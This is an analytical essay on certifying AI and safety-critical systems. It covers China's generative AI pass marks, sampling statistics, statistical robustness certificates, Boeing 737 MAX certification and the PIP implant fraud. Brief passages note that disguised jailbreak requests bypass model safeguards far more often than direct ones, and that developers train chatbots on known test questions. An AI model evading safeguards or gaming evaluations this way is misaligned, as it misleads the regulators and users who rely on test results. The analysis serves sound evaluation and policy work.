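A standard for recruitment software could require providers to measure the share of suitable candidates that the tool misses, report the figure separately for different groups, and set a limit for each. It would also have to define "suitable", since a tool that matches a company's past hiring decisions may copy the company's prejudices. And it would have to specify how much the test CVs vary in wording and layout. In research that Levy and Perl cite, small changes in the form of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20%. A CV tool could be similarly sensitive to formatting, and a test that used only one layout would miss this.

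The reply is weaker on who should choose the limits. How many more suitable women than men a tool may reject is as much a political question as a technical one, but standards committees consist largely of technical experts, many of them from industry. The Commission, which is at least answerable to the European Parliament, could settle such questions through common specifications. Levy and Perl also want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate, although their statistical method for checking it would not cover fairness.

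Buyers can check a tool's accuracy even without an official threshold, because the instructions for use must state how accurate it is and how the provider measured this. If the instructions for a hiring tool state that it finds 90% of suitable candidates, an employer can have experienced recruiters read a sample of the rejected applications. If the tool finds only 70%, the employer can take that evidence to the provider and the authorities, whatever level of accuracy counts as appropriate under the law.

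## China: pass marks for generative AI, and what a sample can show

China sets numerical thresholds for AI safety, whereas the EU requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. A developer must assess a chatbot before opening it to the Chinese public, and under the accompanying technical standard, at least 90% of sampled answers should be free of 31 listed risks. Many of those risks are political, so "safety" here includes censorship.

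### From the developer's test to the public list

The duty comes from China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means most chatbots and image generators open to the public. Companies and research institutes that don't offer generative AI to the public are exempt.

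Developers file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办). According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which call a model already on file, had been registered separately with local offices. An application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

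Some developers also receive a certificate of filing. 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026) describes an event in Guangzhou in October at which 31 companies received one. The certificate shows that a service completed the filing procedure, but a buyer who wants the test scores has to ask the developer.

### The numbers in the standard

The pass marks first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard with the same marks succeeded it in November 2025. That standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

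The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting violence. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical information.

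| What the developer checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data are clean, as judged by people | | 4,000 items | At least 96% |
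| Training data are clean, as judged by software | | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

The third test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

Developers must update the question banks at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 about privacy, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. A model could fail every question on ten risks with 20 questions each and still score about 90% if it got everything else right.

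The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it. The standard also requires developers to screen what users type, so the finished service may do better than the model's score.

### Who runs the tests, and who checks them

The developer can run the tests itself or hire a firm to do it. Under the 2024 document, three senior people had to sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The report could conclude that the developer met the requirements only "partially", provided that it explained the gaps. When the national standard was still a draft, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that almost every developer ran the tests itself.

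The regulator then does its own testing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes the process based on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through it. The developer sets up test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, which tries out the model before launch. If the officials are unhappy, the developer adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. Nobody formally fails, but a service can wait a long time for approval, so the filing works much like a licence. The CAC publishes only successful filings and has not disclosed what its testers ask.

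Officials often ask for more than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the number at 20,000 to 70,000.

After launch, the developer must repeat its own assessment whenever it makes an "important" update, which the standard does not define. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing. Some of the new filings may have been for new versions of old models. But with well over a thousand services on the list, most updates probably do not lead to a change in the filing.

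### What the tests leave out

TC260-003 told developers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for AI that helps people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these, and the national standard dropped the passage. A developer could include test questions about weapons under a broad heading such as endangering national security, but the standard doesn't require any. A model can therefore meet every pass mark without anyone measuring the dangerous capabilities that the British and American government institutes test for.

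The standard doesn't require red-teaming either. As Bit Wise explains, the tests consist of single questions and answers, so a model that refuses a sensitive question may still answer it when the user asks again under a pretext. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which summarises an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, China's rules for frontier AI depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

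Foreign buyers may also disagree with what counts as a pass. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that their publishers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The questions treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a possible threat to national unity. When the project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two replied with statements about the government's good work and named no programmes. A tester in China could mark such replies as safe even if a school in Europe might consider them failures.

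### How much a score can vary by luck

A score on 1,000 questions estimates the model's true rate, the share of clean answers it would give to all questions of the same kind. If the true rate is p and the tester asks n independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 90% and 1,000 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A score of 90% therefore gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92% for the true rate.

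A model whose true rate is 88%, below the pass mark, would on average give 880 clean answers out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about ten. It needs 900 to pass, which is nearly two standard deviations above its average, so its chance of passing is just under 3%.

| True rate of clean answers | Chance of passing a 90% mark on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
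| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test separates an 88% model from a 92% model very well, but it doesn't reliably separate 89% from 91%. A certifier who wanted to be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90% would have to require 916 clean answers. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that truly refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a 10% chance of reaching the 95% mark.

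These figures assume one attempt. A developer that tested the 88% model ten times, with fresh questions each time, would have about a 24% chance of at least one pass. The standard sets no limit on attempts, so a reader of the report would want to know how many the developer made before the one reported.

The result also depends on how the answers are marked. The developer has to check them both by hand and with software, such as keyword lists or a classifier (a second model that sorts answers into categories). If the classifier missed a fifth of the bad answers and made no other mistakes, the model with 88% clean answers would appear to have 90.4%, and asking more questions would not correct the error. Checking by hand offers some protection against this.

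### The rule of three

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without a failure. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the tester can be certain the model never fails. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers would usually get through 1,000 questions without a failure.

A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually draw the line where this chance falls to 5%:

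(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. So nf ≈ 3, and

f ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 1,000 answers without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%.

Suppose the service answers ten million queries a day. A perfect score on 1,000 questions is compatible with anything from no failures to about 30,000 a day, which is a failure rate of 0.3%. The tester would need 30 million answers with no failures to lower that upper bound to one failure a day. A person marking one answer a minute without a break would take 57 years, so software would have to do the marking, and its mistakes would limit what the test could show.

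### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and test questions often aren't. A developer can quickly fill a bank of 1,000 questions by writing 100 and wording each one ten ways. If the model treats all ten wordings alike, the 1,000 answers carry only as much information as 100. The upper bound then rises to 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

An average failure rate, however accurately measured, does not predict what happens when users search for failures. By the same rule of three, if a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one failure. Skilled attackers also choose their attempts deliberately. China Science Daily's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026) describes a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests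 succeeded in 7.6% of cases, while requests disguised in the most effective way succeeded in 53.8%. Someone who finds a method that works can publish it, and thousands of others can use it the same day.

Ordinary use can also differ from the sample. The question banks concentrate on sensitive subjects, while most people ask for recipes or help with homework, so the failure rate across all queries may be much lower than in the test. It could be higher for some users, because a model may become less likely to refuse over a long conversation, which single questions don't reveal. To estimate the failure rate in use, a tester would have to sample real traffic, which requires access to users' conversations and protection for their privacy.

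Finally, the developer may have seen the test questions in advance, and in China it usually has, because it writes them. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to repair faults, but no rule requires developers to use different questions for the final score.

telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that train chatbots to pass the official test, much as tutors prepare students for exams. Guangdong has built a test system with about a million questions. 南方+ says the system covers companies' self-checks, the verification of filings and inspections after launch. If officials draw on the same questions that companies have practised with, the official result partly measures practice, although a bank of that size is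 hard to memorise. The provincial office gets better evidence from questions that the developer has never seen.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose a certificate that states an upper limit on a system's failure rate. They criticise both China's and the EU's rules for setting no measurable limit on risk. China's standard comes closer to setting one than they acknowledge, but its 90% pass mark applies to answers to a question bank, not to failures in use.

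The proposal has two stages. First, a public authority sets two values: δ (delta), the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε (epsilon), the range of variation in the inputs that the system must cope with. For a camera, ε might cover a certain amount of glare. The developer then tests the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

1. The tester picks a random set of inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as photographs in which it recognises a pedestrian.
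2. For each photograph, RoMA creates many slightly altered versions within ε. It records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version.
3. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates how likely a random alteration is to push a wrong answer over the threshold for failure.
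5. gRoMA averages these probabilities over all the photographs and adds a margin of error, which it gets from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The system earns a certificate if the result, including the margin, is no higher than δ. The tester needs the system's confidence scores but not its parameters or code. Anyone with the same access could repeat the test with the same δ and ε, including after an update. The most useful part of the proposal is probably that the authority would have to name an acceptable failure rate in public before seeing any results.

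The guarantee that the system "fails no more often than δ" applies only to random variation within ε, not to deliberate attacks, fairness or conditions outside the chosen range. And because the tester starts with photographs that the system gets right, the calculation leaves out pedestrians the system misses in unaltered photographs. A separate accuracy test would have to count those.

Levy and Perl, for example, describe an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The risk from each condition is how often the car meets it multiplied by the probability of failure when it does. If a car met glare in 1% of its driving and failed in one in a million of those cases, glare alone would contribute a risk of one in 100 million, ten times the limit for all conditions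 combined.

The example contains no test results, and it seems that nobody could produce them at this limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the margin of error below t with a 1% risk of being wrong requires about 2.3/t² photographs, or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion. A computer that processed a billion photographs a second would need 73 years, not counting the altered versions of each one. The paper also sets its limit per hour but calculates failures per altered image, so someone would have to convert one into the other.

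The normal curve makes very rare failures look easier to measure than they are. A one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations from the centre of the curve. A sample of a few thousand altered images will almost never include a result that far out, so the tester has to assume that the curve still fits there. RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. This is encouraging for common failures but gives little evidence that the estimates would be accurate for one-in-a-billion failures.

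Language models are even harder to assess because, when testers introduce random typing errors, the scores often fail the check for a normal distribution, even after the transformation. In one such experiment, RoMA's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until the scores pass the check, and marking the rest as uncertified. The alternative is to test every possible variation, which is impractical for large models.

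The method looks more practical for less demanding limits. Suppose an authority accepted a failure rate of 1% for an image classifier and the tester measured 0.5%. The margin of error could then be half a percentage point, and about 92,000 photographs would be enough.

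## Aircraft: type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to failures that could destroy an airliner. No practical test could show that software meets this limit, so regulators look at how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked the software. This approach has a very good record, but it depends on the specification being right, and the specification was wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

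### How an airliner gets its certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it under two sets of rules, one for the procedure and one for the airworthiness of large aircraft. Sovero (2026), in *Aircraft Certification*, divides the process into up to eight phases. These are the main steps, including those that follow the certificate:

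1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of the application. The FAA writes special conditions for any feature that the rules did not foresee.
2. Engineers carry out a hazard analysis. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped, gave a wrong result or started at the wrong time, and they rate the severity of the effect.
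3. The rating determines how rarely the failure may happen and how strictly the manufacturer must develop any software involved.
4. The manufacturer shows that the design meets each rule, using calculations, laboratory tests, simulations and inspections. Company pilots test the aircraft in flight, and then FAA pilots do.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate. It has no expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it.
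6. The FAA separately approves the factory's production system, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.
7. Manufacturers and airlines report failures in service. If a design proves unsafe, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, change it or stop flying it.

The production step deals with faults that a type certificate cannot cover. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that the approved design included to hold the panel in place.

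The table shows how the severity of a failure determines the rest. DO-178C, in the last column, is the standard for aircraft software.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
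| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

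Engineers can often calculate such rates for hardware. If an aircraft has two independent pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same program fail in the same way at the same time.

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, therefore sets rules for the development work. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirements. They must also measure how much of the program the tests exercise. Suppose a program raises the brake panels on the wings if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make each decision come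 out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Here that takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn.

None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C does not assign failure rates to its software levels. When an engineer puts level A software into a system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the regulator accepts that the development work was strict enough.

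### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years. If the manufacturer changed the software, the count would have to start again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways a tester might try to get around this problem. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the tester would wait about 114 years to see a single failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

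Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system is slow. If p is the probability of failure on each input and the system handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵗᵖ

A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. To keep the probability of failure over ten hours (P) at one in a billion, the probability of failure per input (p) must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing a system that received only one input a day would take about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second, but testers can't reduce how often an aircraft needs steering.

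Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough once they had removed 23. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

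Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict, probably because people make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Testers can't rule out shared failures in very reliable programs either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely miss it, even though the system would be 100 times worse than the limit.

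Butler and Finelli conclude that society must either accept much less reliable systems or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims. Aviation has in effect given up on measuring software reliability by experiment, but it still sets a numerical limit. Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical thresholds. This is largely true for hardware, but for software the number is a target, and the evidence that it has been met is a record of careful work.

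That record is valuable because reviewers can use it to find defects, such as a missing requirement or an untested branch of code, before anyone flies. But no experiment can show that level A work limits failures to one in a billion hours.

### A new version of an old aircraft

The first 737 received its type certificate in 1967. The FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. A new version of an old type must generally meet current rules where it has changed significantly. Older rules can apply to the parts that have not changed, or where meeting the current rules would be impractical or do little for safety. The MAX therefore kept a cockpit warning system that would not have met the current rule for a new design.

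Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX with little retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, so Boeing had a strong reason to present every new feature as minor.

One of these features was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engine housings generated extra lift, which made the pilot's control column easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Certification rules require the column to become harder to pull, so Boeing added MCAS, which turned the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

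The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the airflow) and the g-force were high, and it could turn the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It removed the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft can stall without high g-forces, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

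Boeing's hazard analysis had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The analysis assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the stabiliser's motor. Boeing kept the rating after making MCAS about four times as powerful. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's simulations also left out the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off elsewhere in the cockpit.

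The rating limited how the engineers could build the system. Under the rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

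Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the manual, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

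Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service. If catastrophic failures occurred once in a billion flight hours, a fleet of 400 flying 3,000 hours a year each would average one in about 830 years, but the MAX had two in less than five months.

### Boeing staff who worked for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who check the design on the FAA's behalf but remain on the manufacturer's payroll. The FAA has far too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, and the people who know a system best usually work for the company that designed it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

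An international panel of regulators found in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The transport department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the low-speed version of MCAS, although FAA test pilots did. The House of Representatives' transport committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as the FAA's weak oversight. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

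An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that the FAA's system was sound overall and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. This is at least partly right, because engineers working on a new type could have made the same assumption about how quickly pilots react. But a new type would have needed a modern warning system, which might have helped crews who faced several alarms at once.

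Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS, and American and French investigators thought it paid too little attention to the pilots' actions. Boeing's hazard analysis could have been bad under either view, because Boeing had counted on the pilots as the safeguard.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. They must also train for it in a simulator.

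In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot, and about significant changes to it. The FAA must check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features, including assumptions about pilots, before it delegates work on those features. It also approves the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face fines for pressuring them.

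The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and in September 2025 it gave part of that work back to Boeing. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing employees who raised safety concerns could still face retaliation. The FAA also remains under pressure to approve aircraft faster. According to *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*, on the German trade site airliners.de, transport secretary Sean Duffy wanted quicker approval of new airliners while the FAA was holding back the 737 MAX 10 over a software problem.

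### Has certified software ever crashed an airliner?

Levy and Perl repeat a claim often made for DO-178, that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. The inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes traced them to the design of MCAS and found no error in its code. The software moved the stabiliser when one sensor reported a steep angle, as its specification required. Under DO-178, software fails when it departs from its requirements, so by that definition MCAS did not fail and the crashes do not contradict the claim.

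A second piece of certified software on the MAX did depart from its requirements. Boeing's requirements called for a warning on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and put off fixing it. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because it could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after earlier flights. Given that finding, the claim holds only if it refers to the main cause of a crash.

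Other aircraft have had close calls. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down without warning, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight control software could not handle a rare pattern of false sensor data. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost height. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data on aircraft with a recent software version. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, which for most meant going back to the previous version.

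The record is still remarkable, given how many hours airliners fly under software control. It is good evidence that DO-178 keeps coding errors from causing crashes, but much weaker evidence that the engineers specified the right behaviour.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Engineers can trace lines of ordinary code to written requirements, but they can't do this with a neural network's parameters, because the network learns its behaviour from data. Measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised is also useless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

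The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide "learning assurance" instead, which means showing that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will work, that the training was properly controlled, and that the finished model performs well on separate test data. Its March 2024 guidance still excludes machine learning from level A and B components, at least until the industry has more experience with it. This rules out neural networks in functions where an error could destroy the aircraft, such as flight control, or kill a few people.

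EASA's rule excluding neural networks from more critical functions is only as reliable as the hazard analysis that rates those functions. Boeing rated MCAS "major" in normal flight, which corresponds to level C, so on that rating alone, the rule would not have barred a neural network from performing MCAS's function.

The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. This is a level D function, because the pilot can ignore bad advice. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would count as compliance. The account of the project's success comes from Cofer, who works for Collins and so is an interested party. Both regulators want models that stay fixed after approval, because a network that kept learning in service would gradually become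 a different system from the one they had examined.

SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a common aviation standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first edition will cover only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C, according to slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). There is no agreement on levels A and B. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. The first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report for 2025, and a German research paper still called the standard "forthcoming" in August.

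Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's more fundamental objection is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Such measurements can support a claim about common errors, but Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't feasibly establish that failures are as rare as level A requires. This is a good reason to begin with less critical systems, such as those that give advice about cruising altitudes.

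EASA is meanwhile turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it says respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, applying them to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency was moving towards such requirements.

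EASA (2026) opened a new version of the guidance for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. It may also loosen the limits slightly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the draft, describes a "net safety benefit" rule under which a system that made flying safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower than its hazards would normally require, unless a failure could be catastrophic. There is a case for this, since a strict rule can keep out a system that would save lives. But the developer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had flown much, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as Boeing's estimate of pilots' reactions was.

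For a few small functions, researchers can avoid the statistical problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied simplified versions of a future system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The correct advice for each situation is stored in a table, but the table for the real system is too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the simplified tables, checked it against every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table. In flight, the computer would look in the small table first and use the network only if it found nothing there. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the small table corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system needed almost 1,000 times less storage than the original table.

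This gives the right answer for every entry, with no need to estimate a failure rate, because the table already contains all the answers. The entries are points on a grid, so a real encounter that falls between two points has to be matched to a nearby one. A camera that looks for a runway has no such table, since even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. If the original table gives the wrong advice for some encounter, the combined system will give the same wrong advice.

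## Medical devices: the PIP implants and software that changes after approval

Aviation regulators issue certificates themselves, even where the manufacturer's staff do much of the checking. The European Union relies on notified bodies, which the manufacturer chooses and pays, to certify riskier medical devices. One of them, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for years while PIP was secretly filling breast implants with unapproved silicone. The EU has since tightened its rules on audits, but manufacturers still pay for the audits. AI adds another difficulty, because the software in a medical device can change after approval.

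### The gel that auditors never saw

PIP needed a CE mark to sell its implants in the EU, and for this TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and, later, its design file. The quality system consisted of PIP's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. TÜV approved it in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. PIP had to submit the design file after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class. The file named a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil, and TÜV certified the design in March 2004.

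By then PIP was no longer following the design. According to a 2023 judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, criminal investigators established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. TÜV gave notice of its audits, and employees hid the gel when they heard one was coming. According to a lower court, TÜV also took no implants away for analysis. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, "not to test the final products", and that PIP gave its auditors extensive false paperwork. A patient who saw the CE mark would probably have taken it as a statement about the implant itself.

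The fraud left a trace in PIP's purchase records. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but left its NuSil purchases unchanged. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that doctors noticed the implants ruptured unusually often. France's health products agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the other gel, which Le Quotidien du Médecin describes as a cheap homemade product. TÜV suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation within two weeks. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Courts later convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud. About 300,000 women had received the implants,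 according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). A lawyer for the victims, quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin, put the number at 400,000.

### What a certifier has to look for

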